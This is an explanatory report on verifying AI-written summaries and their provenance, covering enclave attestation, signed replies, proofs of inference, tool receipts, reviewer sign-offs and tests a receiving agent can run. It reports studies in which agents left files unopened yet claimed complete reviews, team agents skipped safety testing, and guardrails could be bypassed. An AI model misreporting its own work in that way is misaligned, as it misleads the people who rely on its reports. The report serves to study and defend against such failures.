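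C also has to trust the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in trusted execution environments.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies remote attestation to guardrails, programs that check an agent's messages or actions. A developer might advertise a guardrail and then not run it. In this system, a public program in the enclave passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. The developer supplies the agent as a private input, so nobody else has to see it.

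The system was tested on Amazon's servers with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The reader's check caught every change in 10 trials that altered the guardrail's code, 100 that altered the attestation and 100 that altered the agent's response. Running in the enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower. Producing an attestation took about a tenth of a second, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one, but still only 19 cents an hour.

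The paper warns that a valid proof "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety". One reason is that guardrails make mistakes. Llama Guard 3, one of the two guardrails tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and 41% of its alarms were false. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can also study it and look for ways to bypass it. A flaw in the public program might also let the private agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail.

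To reduce that last risk, Jin and colleagues suggest allowing only prompts as private input, since a prompt can't execute commands. That makes sense for guardrails but helps less with summaries, because A's operator could use a private prompt to ask for a one-sided summary.

The language model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the enclave, and the public program sent it requests over the internet. A program can check that it has reached the genuine service, but the enclave can't measure a model running on another company's computers. If A works this way, C learns that a known program sent P's notice to a company and returned the response, but C still has to decide whether to trust that company.

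### AEX

The company could sign its replies itself. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a way to do this without changing how existing services work. The service adds a signed field to each reply, tying a hash of the request to a hash of the response. If A's request contained P's notice, C can check that the company signed this summary as its reply to that request.

Part of the motivation is that customers don't always get the model they pay for. The paper cites an audit that found 17 unofficial services claiming to be compatible with official model APIs. Of the endpoints the audit tested, 45.83% failed a check of the model's identity.

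The customer can have the signature cover the whole request or only certain fields. If the customer lists the fields to cover, the signature also records which of them were absent, so an intermediary can't quietly fill one in. For replies that arrive in pieces, AEX builds a chain of hashes. Each new value is a hash of the previous value and the latest piece:

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁, H(pieceᵢ))

Losing, adding or reordering a piece changes the final value. If A's summary ended with the age limit and the last piece never arrived, C could tell that something was missing.

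AEX also covers changes made after the model replies. Suppose the model wrote "Drug X cut relapses by a quarter in adults under 65", and a program run by A's operator shortened it. The company signs a receipt containing the hash of the original reply. The operator's program signs a second receipt linking that hash to the hash of the shortened text. C can check that both receipts contain the same hash of the original reply and see who made the change.

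But C can verify the chain without the original reply, and may never receive it. From the hashes alone, C can tell that the text changed, but not that the age limit is missing. To learn that, C would have to ask for the original reply, which it could then check against the company's receipt.

Guan lists what AEX doesn't prove:

- that the reply is true;
- that no hidden prompt, document search or policy system influenced it;
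- which model weights or hardware produced it;
- that the reader can see every intermediate version;
- that a rewrite is correct, reasonable or no larger than necessary.

A dishonest company can also sign a false account of its own service. Guan therefore treats AEX as an addition to hardware attestation, and an enclave could do the signing. The paper reports only local tests of a prototype, so it gives no evidence of how AEX would work at a large provider.

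### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A provider can also prove mathematically which model ran. It first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The commitment works much like a hash. After running the model on a prompt, which is called inference, the provider computes a proof that a model with those weights turned that prompt into the answer. C can check the proof without having the weights or trusting the hardware. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also reveals nothing about the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests using such proofs to detect when a routing service has secretly substituted a cheaper model or an attacker has changed the output.

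The main obstacle has been the computing time that proofs require. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate of 18 days for a reply of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which assumes a separate proof for each token. Newer systems are much faster, partly because they can process a finished text in one pass.

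| System | Model size | Proving speed | Compared with an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 figure | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds per pass | Not given |
| zkLLM, measured again in 2026 | 7 billion | 33.6 seconds for 1,024 tokens | 341 times as long |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 401 billion, with 16 billion used per token | About 111 tokens per second | 71 to 93 times as long |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 41 to 50 times as long |

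The second row comes from a single run reported in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). The speed figure for FlashProve, Anthropic's system, comes from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), and the overhead figure comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). The hardware and the definition of an ordinary run vary, so the figures in the last column are only roughly comparable.

Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents, which is affordable for an important document. But the proof is 135 MiB, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. The proof is also not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 such proofs would reveal a secret model's weights, so Sable currently suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 19 MB.

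Both systems generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. The usual arithmetic rounds at each step, so its results depend on the order of the operations, and a proof needs a function that gives exactly one answer for each input. In Sable's main test, the whole-number version's top-ranked token matched the ordinary model's in 86.3% of positions, so if A serves the ordinary model, it can't always prove its summaries this way.

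A proof can also cover less than C might expect. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default checks only one token, the model's top choice after the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but with a looser test. If someone cuts a reply short, it still verifies as a shorter reply. For example, if A's model wrote "Drug X cut relapses by a quarter, but only in adults under 65", someone could delete everything after "quarter" and the remaining words could still pass. Sable's proof covers the rule for when the model stops, so it should catch such a cut.

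Some systems save time by checking only a sample of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to the model's internal values and reveals only those along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds and is good at detecting a substantially different model, but gives weaker guarantees than a full proof.

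Song's system also checks samples. It works with the arithmetic that providers already use, but at its default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Removing an age limit from a summary would take far fewer changes. Lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Even then, Song doesn't claim to protect against small changes to the output.

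### Running the model again

If A used a model with public weights, C could run it on the same notice and compare the results. But the same model can give different answers even with the same settings. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different outputs because of rounding, even though the model was supposed to choose its top-ranked token every time.

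Their method, DiFR, allows for this. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, with the random numbers coming from a starting value called a seed. If C has the seed, it can reproduce the random part and calculate a score for each possible token *i*:

*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*

Here *ℓᵢ* is the model's own score for the token, *gᵢ* is the random number and *T* controls how much the randomness matters. The model chooses the token with the highest *z*. For each token in the summary, C measures how far its *z* falls below that of the token C would have chosen. C then compares the average gap with the averages from honest runs.

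With the correct seed, more than 98% of tokens match. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a version of it compressed to 4 bits per weight. Detecting subtler changes took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A's summary has about ten, so C would have to combine many summaries to detect a small change in the model. Deleting several words by hand might produce larger gaps, but the study didn't test that.

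Rerunning the model takes little computation compared with a cryptographic proof. C can feed the whole summary through the model at once, which is typically three to five times faster per token than writing it. But C needs the exact prompt, the method of choosing tokens, usually the seed, and the weights, so customers of companies that keep their weights secret can't use this method. C also needs P's notice for the rerun, and could simply compare that with the summary instead.

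### Tool receipts and public logs

These methods start from the text the model received, but C may also want to know how A got that text. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the software around an agent signs a receipt each time the agent uses a tool. The receipt contains the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and output. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a search it never made.

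Basu tested this on 1,800 scripted replies, 1,200 of them with deliberate errors. The system detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6% of wrong counts, such as five emails where the tool had found three. The check took less than 15 milliseconds per reply.

For drug X, a receipt could show that A's software fetched a text with the same hash as P's notice. If C received the complete set of receipts, it would also see whether A had fetched a press release. But the system would probably treat "Drug X cuts relapses by a quarter" as an inference from the notice, and for inferences it checks only that the starting facts appear in the tool's output. The notice contains both the 20% and the 15%, so the sentence could pass even though it omits the age limit.

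Basu's receipts protect the operator from its own model, but they don't stop the operator from deceiving C. The same secret key creates and checks each receipt, so anyone who can verify one can also forge one. For C to rely on them, A's software would need an ordinary digital signature, and C would need a reason to trust whoever held the key. Song makes the same objection to receipts from a model provider, calling them "a statement by the party whose cheating we want to detect".

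A public log makes it harder for A to change its account later. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes such a system in RFC 9943. It is called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. A signs a statement and sends it to a log service. If the statement meets the service's rules, the service records it in a log that allows only additions and returns a receipt showing that it was added. C can verify the receipt without contacting the service.

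If A registered every summary and retraction in the log, C could check for a retraction before relying on an old summary. Auditors could also sample from everything A had registered, rather than from a set A had picked for them. But a statement in the log can still be false, and auditors can't use the log to find summaries that A never registered.

Individuals have also proposed formats for receipts that would record what AI agents do, some of them based on SCITT. Anyone can submit such a proposal as an Internet-Draft. An individual's draft has no formal standing in the IETF unless the organization adopts it, and it may expire before that happens. The names of drafts adopted by a working group normally begin with "draft-ietf-", while those of individual drafts usually include an author's name.

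### The age limit is still missing

Suppose A does everything right. Its program is public and takes no private input, the model runs inside the enclave, and A registers the attestation in a log. C can now be confident that this program turned P's exact notice into the exact sentence "Drug X cuts relapses by a quarter". But the sentence still omits the age limit, because the model wrote a bad summary even though the program worked as designed.

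Basu makes the same point about cryptographic proofs, which are valid even when a model correctly computes a false answer. Anyone who takes "verified" on A's summary as a claim about its accuracy will be misled.

Attestation helps C use A's track record, because an attestation that covers the model can show that the operator hasn't replaced it since C checked a sample of A's summaries. If 10 of 200 sampled summaries were unfaithful, 5% remains a reasonable guide to the error rate for similar texts, but C still doesn't know whether this particular summary is unfaithful.

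### Attesting a checker as well

A could run a second program in the enclave to check the summary against the notice. The attestation would then cover the notice, the summary and the checker's result, so C would learn that a known checker had passed this pair of texts. Unlike proof of how A wrote the summary, this is direct evidence about whether the summary is faithful to the notice.

This design is an inference from Proof-of-Guardrail, and Jin and colleagues did not test it. The closest thing in their experiments was Loki, a fact-checking program that compares an agent's claims with web search results. A fidelity checker would instead compare those claims with the source.

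If C has the notice, it can run the checker itself and doesn't need an attestation. The design is more useful when C isn't allowed to see the source. For example, the checker could read a confidential hospital record inside the enclave and release only the verdict and a hash of the record. If the hospital had signed the same hash, C would know that the checker had used the genuine record. The hospital should add random data before hashing, because otherwise an outsider could test guesses about the contents of a short record against the hash. An attested checker could also save work when thousands of agents receive the same summary, since one run would serve them all.

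How much a pass is worth depends on the checker's error rate. Loki passed 61% of true claims and 19% of false ones. If C had thought a claim equally likely to be true or false, a pass would raise its chance of being true to 76%. The models in Zyskind's study, which had the cited papers to check against, did better, passing 94% of correct statements and 13% of wrong ones. Even with those rates, much depends on how good the summarizer was in the first place:

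| Share of statements correct before the check | Chance that a statement is correct after a pass |
|---|---|
| 20% | 64% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 90% | 98% |

These figures are for single statements. If a summary contained ten correct statements and the checker's mistakes were independent, all ten would pass only 54% of the time. A's operator would soon want a more lenient rule, which would let more errors through.

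The operator could also keep generating summaries until one passed. If a checker passes 13% of wrong summaries, and its mistakes are independent, at least one of five wrong summaries will pass about half the time. A could attest only that one, and C wouldn't know about the other four. Because the checker is public, the operator could do this on its own computer first.

This is a good reason to attest the summarizer together with the checker. The program could derive its random seed from the notice, so repeated runs would give nearly the same summary and the operator would have little to choose from. It could also publish both passes and failures. The operator could still stop the program before it published a failure, so C should treat a missing verdict with suspicion.

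C also needs to know which errors the checker misses. A checker might catch 87% of wrong statements overall and still miss most omitted age limits, if such omissions were rare in its test set. Before relying on a pass for drug X, C would need results on clinical-trial summaries from which someone had deliberately removed a limit on age, dose or duration.

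## Reviewers who sign for a summary

A's operator could also ask a reviewer, R, to compare the summary with the notice and sign off on it. A sign-off is a statement by a named person or system, other than the producer, that it has reviewed a text and accepts it. R could be a doctor, an editor or another AI agent.

### What a sign-off should state

If R signs only the words "reviewed and approved", C learns very little. R might have read an earlier draft, or checked the spelling without opening P's notice. A more useful sign-off for A's summary would look like this:

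| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | R's name or key, and whom R works for |
| Text reviewed | Hash of the summary |
| Sources opened | P's notice, read in full, with its hash |
| Checks made | Compared every number, patient group and degree of certainty with the notice; listed the notice's findings and looked for each one in the summary |
| Not checked | The trial data and other research on drug X |
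| R answers for | Fidelity to the notice, but not the truth of its findings |

C can recompute the hashes but has to take R's word for the rest, though the detail still helps. Anyone who had done these checks properly would have refused to sign "Drug X cuts relapses by a quarter", because it leaves out the age limit. If R signed it anyway, C could point to a specific check that R skipped or got wrong. If R had signed only "reviewed and approved", R could reply that nobody had asked about patient groups.

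### Tying approval to the text and its sources

The hash of the summary stops anyone from moving R's approval to a different text. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, studied publishing software that works this way. When a checker approves an answer, the software stores a receipt with the answer's hash, an identifier for the user's request, and an identifier for the requirements the answer had to meet. It publishes an answer only if all three match.

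They took 65 approved answers and changed one thing at a time. The software blocked publication whenever the answer, the request or the requirements had changed. But when only the evidence had changed, it published all 65, because the receipt didn't cover the evidence. Similarly, if P corrected its notice after R signed, the summary's hash would still match and R's approval would look current. Including the notice's hash in the sign-off avoids this, as long as C compares it with the hash of P's latest version.

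*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which concerns AI agents that draft rules for sharing data, adds protection against agents approving their own work. Each approval covers one exact draft, works once and soon expires. It comes from a service that no agent can reach, and a log records who approved the draft. The design also limits how many flagged drafts each person may handle in a given period and publishes the length of the queue. Without a limit, a busy reviewer could approve everything unread, and an agent whose drafts always passed would in effect be publishing them itself.

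Signing a summary doesn't make the review behind it any better. In *Beyond the Document*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) describe work packages signed by both a producer and an approver. They point out that matching hashes don't establish who the approver is or whether the contents are accurate.

### CAWG identity assertions

The signature on a C2PA record normally belongs to a piece of software or hardware. To record people and organizations, C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* points to specifications from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG). Under version 1.0 of the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024), R could add a signature to A's manifest as follows:

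1. A's software prepares its C2PA assertions, such as the hard binding and the ingredient entry for P's notice.
2. R chooses which of them to sign for, and the software lists these with their hashes.
3. R signs the list with a key linked to R's identity.
4. The software adds the list and R's signature to the manifest as a further C2PA assertion, called an identity assertion. It then signs the C2PA claim, which covers everything.

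R's signature therefore covers only the entries R chose. If R leaves out the entry about A's software version, R takes no position on it. Others can add their own identity assertions, and one assertion can cover another, so a hospital could add one that endorses R's.

According to the specification, R's signature should generally indicate "authorization of or active participation in the production" of the file. That doesn't cover accuracy, so R could be an expert who compared every word with the notice or a manager who approved publication without reading it. To turn the identity assertion into a sign-off, A's software would need to add a custom C2PA assertion with the entries in the table above, and R would have to include it in the signed list.

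The Creator Assertions Working Group also allows redaction of identity assertions, so B could remove R's sign-off just as it could remove A's ingredient record. C would see that an identity assertion was missing, but not whose it was.

### Institutions that attach consequences to sign-off

R has more reason to be careful if R faces consequences for a bad sign-off. Under the EU's AI Act, reviewing some AI-written texts has legal consequences. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) has required anyone who uses AI to write or alter text that informs the public on matters of public interest to disclose that they did so, unless the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

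Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2026) say that, for a text to count as reviewed, one or more people with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine its substance and at least check the facts. Automated review, spell-checking and quick approval without real engagement don't qualify. If an AI system makes a substantive change after the sign-off, the exception no longer applies. The public should be able to easily find the identity and contact details of the responsible person or organization. According to a European Commission (2026) communication, the guidelines will apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages.

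The exception is of limited use to C. It covers only published text, so it wouldn't apply if B sent its brief to C privately. It also removes the label without replacing it, so C can't tell from an unlabelled article whether a person wrote it, an editor carefully reviewed an AI draft, or the publisher ignored the law. Fines for a missing disclosure can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, with lower limits for small companies. But if an editor examined A's summary properly and still missed the age limit, the publisher would owe no fine under this article, because the editor would have met the condition for the exception.

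Under Rule 11 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a court paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its factual claims have or are likely to have supporting evidence and that its legal arguments have a proper basis. If an opponent challenges the paper, the lawyer normally has 21 days to withdraw or correct it before the opponent can ask the court for sanctions.

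The rule applies to people who sign what others wrote. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming case, a lawyer used an AI tool to draft a motion that cited nine cases, eight of which didn't exist. In February 2025 the judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case, and fined two colleagues $1,000 each because their signatures were on the motion and they hadn't checked it. A similar rule for AI reviewers would have to hold the operator responsible.

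The threat of sanctions hasn't stopped such errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) reports a growing number of court decisions about invented citations since *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer filed a brief citing cases that a chatbot had made up. In one later case, neither the lawyer who filed the brief nor the trial court noticed that citations were invented. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court then vacated.

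Certified translation comes closest to a sign-off on fidelity. American immigration rules, for example, require translators to certify that a translation is complete and accurate, and that they are competent in the language. The translator doesn't vouch for the original, so a translation of a forged birth certificate can still be accurate. This is the same division as in the last row of R's sign-off. But translators usually certify their own work, so no second person has looked at it. A summary also can't be complete, so R needs a narrower promise, such as that the summary keeps every limit on who benefits from the drug.

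### How well people catch errors

Human review can greatly reduce errors. *For the record*, a review of research on software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors in summaries may be harder to spot, because a misheard word often looks odd on the page but a false claim such as "Drug X cuts relapses by a quarter" reads naturally. *For the record* also cites simulations in which serious errors persisted. In simulated use, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes editing each draft note, and reviewers would struggle to spend that long on each summary from an agent that produced thousands a day.

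Omissions may be harder for people to notice, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't there. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reaches this conclusion about AI summaries of patient records and recommends giving doctors access to the source notes. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a reviewer of a legal draft can look up a suspicious citation, but can find a missing precedent only by repeating the research.

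R's task is easier than a lawyer's in this respect because a summary has a fixed set of sources. R only has to search P's notice to find the missing age limit. But R does have to open the notice, so the sign-off should list the sources R read. Source links would help R check the summary's statements faster, but they wouldn't help R find the omission.

Reviewing is also difficult when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of AI-written clinical text that found hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in thirty items may reasonably read the next one less carefully, but at high volume those rates still produce many errors.

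### How well models catch errors

A model reviewer doesn't get tired, but it can still skip checks it judges not worthwhile. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts by a smaller Claude model. It was told that each lookup took 3 minutes and each missed error wasted 10 hours. On those figures, checking every line saves time overall if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. The true rate was 30%, but when the prompt gave it as 3%, the reviewer made about 7 fewer lookups per draft.

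That was a sensible response to false information, but the reviewer missed errors as a result. In a related test, the same model caught 32% of defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. So if A's operator tells a model reviewer that A is nearly always right, the reviewer's approval may mean little. C could see this if the sign-off recorded how many statements R looked up.

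The reviewer's instructions matter too. Alpay and Alpay tested a checker from working software on 900 AI-written answers that people had already compared with their sources. The checker was instructed to judge several things together, including whether the answer met the request and whether the evidence supported it. It approved 96% of the answers with unsupported content (291 of 302) and 95% of the supported ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was supported.

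They then gave the same model a simpler prompt, which asked only whether the evidence supported every factual statement. About 22% of the 300 summaries had unsupported content. With this prompt, the model approved 21% of those and 81% of the rest, so 7% of the summaries it approved had unsupported content. The model had only 14 billion parameters, and a current one might do better with either prompt. But only the simpler prompt produced approvals that C had a reason to rely on, which shows why R's sign-off should list specific checks.

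Model reviewers are particularly poor at noticing omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes from consultation transcripts. In each pair, one note was sound and the other omitted, added or altered a fact. They gave judging models the transcript and measured how often each model scored the flawed note lower. Across eight judge setups, this rate was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance.

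Rewording the prompt or taking a vote among several answers didn't help much. What helped was making the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues tested two versions:

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Sound notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Same procedure in a single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

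C should give a flag from such a reviewer much more weight than a pass. Suppose C thinks a note is equally likely to be sound or to have an omission. With the first method, a flag raises the chance of an omission to 90%, but a pass raises the chance that the note is sound to only 56%. With the second method, a pass raises it to only 60%. A sign-off on A's summary from such a reviewer would therefore do little to reassure C that the summary hasn't left out an age limit.

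Results also vary widely between systems. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) put errors into scientific papers and found that the better reviewing systems caught more than 80% of some types of error. Two open models trained to review machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of the errors in such papers. C therefore learns almost nothing from a label such as "AI-reviewed" unless it names the system and C can look up how that system performed on similar texts.

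### When a second reviewer helps

Suppose a summary makes 20 claims, and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Now add reviewers who correct some of the errors and introduce none of their own:

| Review | Chance that a given claim is still wrong | Summaries with no wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% |
| One reviewer, who corrects 60% of errors | 2% | 67% |
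| A second, who corrects 60% of what is left | 0.8% | 85% |
| A second, who corrects 30% of what is left | 1.4% | 75% |
| A second, who misses the same errors as the first | 2% | 67% |

In the last row, C receives two signatures, but they are no more useful than one. The difference between 67% and 85% depends entirely on whether the second reviewer finds what the first one missed.

A second reviewer can catch many errors the first missed if it is a different model, but rerunning the same model may add nothing. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven reviewing systems. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors.

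A less accurate system can be the best second reviewer. Refine.ink, a commercial service, caught only 57 errors, but it found the most errors that no other system caught. It cost about $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

The reviewers' mistakes were still far from independent. If they had been, the chance of all eleven systems missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and at least one system would probably have caught each of the 100 errors. Instead, all eleven missed the same seven errors, each an omission. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. Some errors are hard for any reviewer to catch, so the overlap doesn't prove that the models share a particular flaw. But the effect on C is the same, because adding more models wouldn't have caught those seven. Litvak also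 didn't measure false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors tended to make more comments overall.

The table above counts only the claims a summary makes, so it doesn't account for omissions. Suppose a quarter of the summaries also omit something important, and the first reviewer catches 37% of those omissions, as the better of the two methods did in Fox and colleagues' tests. The share of sound summaries after one review would then fall from 67% to 56%.

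A reviewer can also miss the same errors as the writer. If R runs on the same model as A, R may find A's wording natural for the same reason that A chose it. Such a review can still be useful, as Zyskind's models rejected most of their own wrong statements when they checked the cited papers as a separate task. But a different model, or a person, is a better choice for the second signature. The sign-off should name the model behind an AI reviewer so that C can tell whether two approvals came from the same model.

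### One agent responsible for the whole text

More reviewers can also mean less checking if each one assumes that another has done it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose between them.

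With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other Claude models, and about 5 points or less with two less capable ones. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to try to fix harm when they noticed it. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender, the gaps were smaller and the same behaviours explained them less well.

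Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager. They also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable approach was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and for one programmer to be responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any part of the program.

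These were programming tasks with conflicting goals, and all the agents were Claude models, so the numbers don't apply to summaries. But something similar could easily happen with drug X. A reviewer of B's brief could confirm that it matches A's summary and assume that someone else had compared the summary with P's notice. Each reviewer would sign honestly for their own step, but nobody would have checked the brief's advice against the trial. B's operator could make one reviewer responsible for making sure the brief is faithful to P's notice, with access to every text in between and the authority to change the brief or stop it from going out.

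## How a receiving agent can test whether a stated lineage is honest

Suppose B sends C its brief on drug X with a full account of its lineage. The account names P's notice as the source, links each claim to a passage and carries R's sign-off. C saw none of this happen, so any part of the account could be false, through dishonesty or carelessness. C usually can't tell which, but doesn't need to know to decide whether to rely on the brief.

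### Five ways a lineage can be false

B may have cited a source that doesn't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses that ten AI systems gave as sources. Between 5% and 18% didn't open, depending on the system. Real pages also disappear, so the researchers looked up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Dead addresses with no archived copy, 3% to 13% of all those tested, had probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete. The systems are old by now. Three models cut their dead links to under 1% when they could call a link-checking program.

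A link that opens can still lead to the wrong source. Jeong (2026), in *OpenBioRQ*, checked 4,863 citations by agents answering biomedical questions. Only 0.7% failed to open, but 15.9% of the rest led to a paper that didn't support the claim. That figure is based on a language model's judgements, and using a second model from a different family gave 10.6%. One agent reported that a vaccine was about 91% effective, which was roughly right, but cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes the same problem with numbers in papers by AI research agents. A number can appear somewhere in an agent's results but come from a different experiment than the paper says, so the reader has to check which run produced it.

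B may also have left a source out. If B used a press release from the drug's maker but listed only P's notice, every link in the account could still be sound.

B might also have left out a step, working from A's summary but citing P's notice directly, so C would assume one rewrite when there were two. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested something similar with 24 files of evidence about computer networks, each with one visible defect planted in it. In some, a monitoring summary was presented as raw output from a device. Two AI verifiers accepted all 24, while a simple rule-based program rejected them all and accepted the six clean files. The program had the easier job because its rules targeted exactly those defects, but C can write such rules too. For example, its software could refuse to treat any text as P's original unless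 it carries P's signature.

Finally, the review may never have taken place. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, such as mathematical proofs awaiting sign-off. They counted a file as opened if even one line unique to it reached the model. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report was misleading because it claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Nobody had pressed the agents to hide anything. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

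### Which evidence exposes which falsehood

| What is false | Signature | Source links | Attested pipeline | Sign-off | Access to the originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source is invented | Only if the supposed publisher signs its texts | Yes, if C opens them | Only if the program checks the publisher's signature | Yes, if the reviewer looked for the source | Yes, because C can't find one |
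| The source is real but doesn't support the claim | No | Yes, if C reads the passage in context | Only if it includes a checker | Yes, if the reviewer compared the texts | Yes |
| A source is missing from the account | No | No | Yes, if it records every input | Only if the reviewer saw every input | Sometimes |
| A step is missing from the account | No | No | Yes, if it covers every step | Only if the reviewer saw the texts in between | Shows the damage, but not the step |
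| The sign-off never happened | Exposes a forged sign-off, but not a careless one | No | Yes, if it records what the reviewer opened | No, since this is the claim in doubt | Shows errors the reviewer should have caught |

The signature column is mostly "no" because B can sign a false account as easily as a true one. But the signature stops B from later denying that it gave the account, which matters if C wants to hold B responsible for it.

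The value of the other evidence depends on who or what wrote it. Wang and colleagues distinguish entries that the software around an agent records during a run, entries that a person or model infers afterwards, and entries that the agent declares about itself, which they consider the weakest. They also found no mention of protection against later changes in the published descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed. So if B's account includes a log of the files R opened, C should ask whether R's own software wrote the log and whether anyone could have edited it.

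### Why omissions are the hardest to find

If B leaves a source out of its account or a fact out of its brief, C has no link to follow for the missing item. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and asked language models to find them. The models caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. The study mostly used open models answering without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger setups may do better. People may also do better, since physicians in a study that Fox and colleagues cite caught planted omissions in clinical notes about as often as factual errors.

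To find a missing fact, C has to start from the source. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) offers a way to do this. C would change one fact in P's notice, for example from "under 65" to "under 45", and have a model calculate how probable B's text is given each version. The probability should change a lot if B's text reports the age limit, and hardly at all if it omits it. C would need a model that provides the probability of each word, and would have to choose which facts to change.

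To find a missing source, C needs a complete record of what went in, which is hard to get in software engineering too. SLSA, a standard for recording how software was built, requires a complete list of outside settings at its Level 3. But VirtusLab's engineering guide, *Build Provenance and Attestations*, points out that completeness is only "best effort" even at that level, because a script can download a file without anything recording it. The guide advises marking such a record as incomplete instead of copying in what the script was supposed to use.

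An agent with web access can bypass a record in the same way. C can expect a complete record only if the agent has no other source of information, for instance because it runs in an enclave that accepts only the listed inputs.

Without such a record, C can sometimes detect an unlisted source by checking the originals. If B's brief describes drug X as well tolerated and P's notice doesn't mention side effects, B either took the claim from somewhere else or made it up. But if the press release only influenced what B left out, C could read the whole notice without learning that B had used the press release. C might still notice what the brief omits, which matters more than identifying the source.

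### How many links to check

C can check a random sample of links in a long text. If a share *f* of the links are false, each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a sound one. The chance that *k* checks find at least one false link is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

| Share of links that are false | Chance that 10 checks find one | Chance that 22 checks find one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
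|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 20% | 230 |
| 5% | 40% | 68% | 45 |
| 10% | 65% | 90% | 22 |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 11 |

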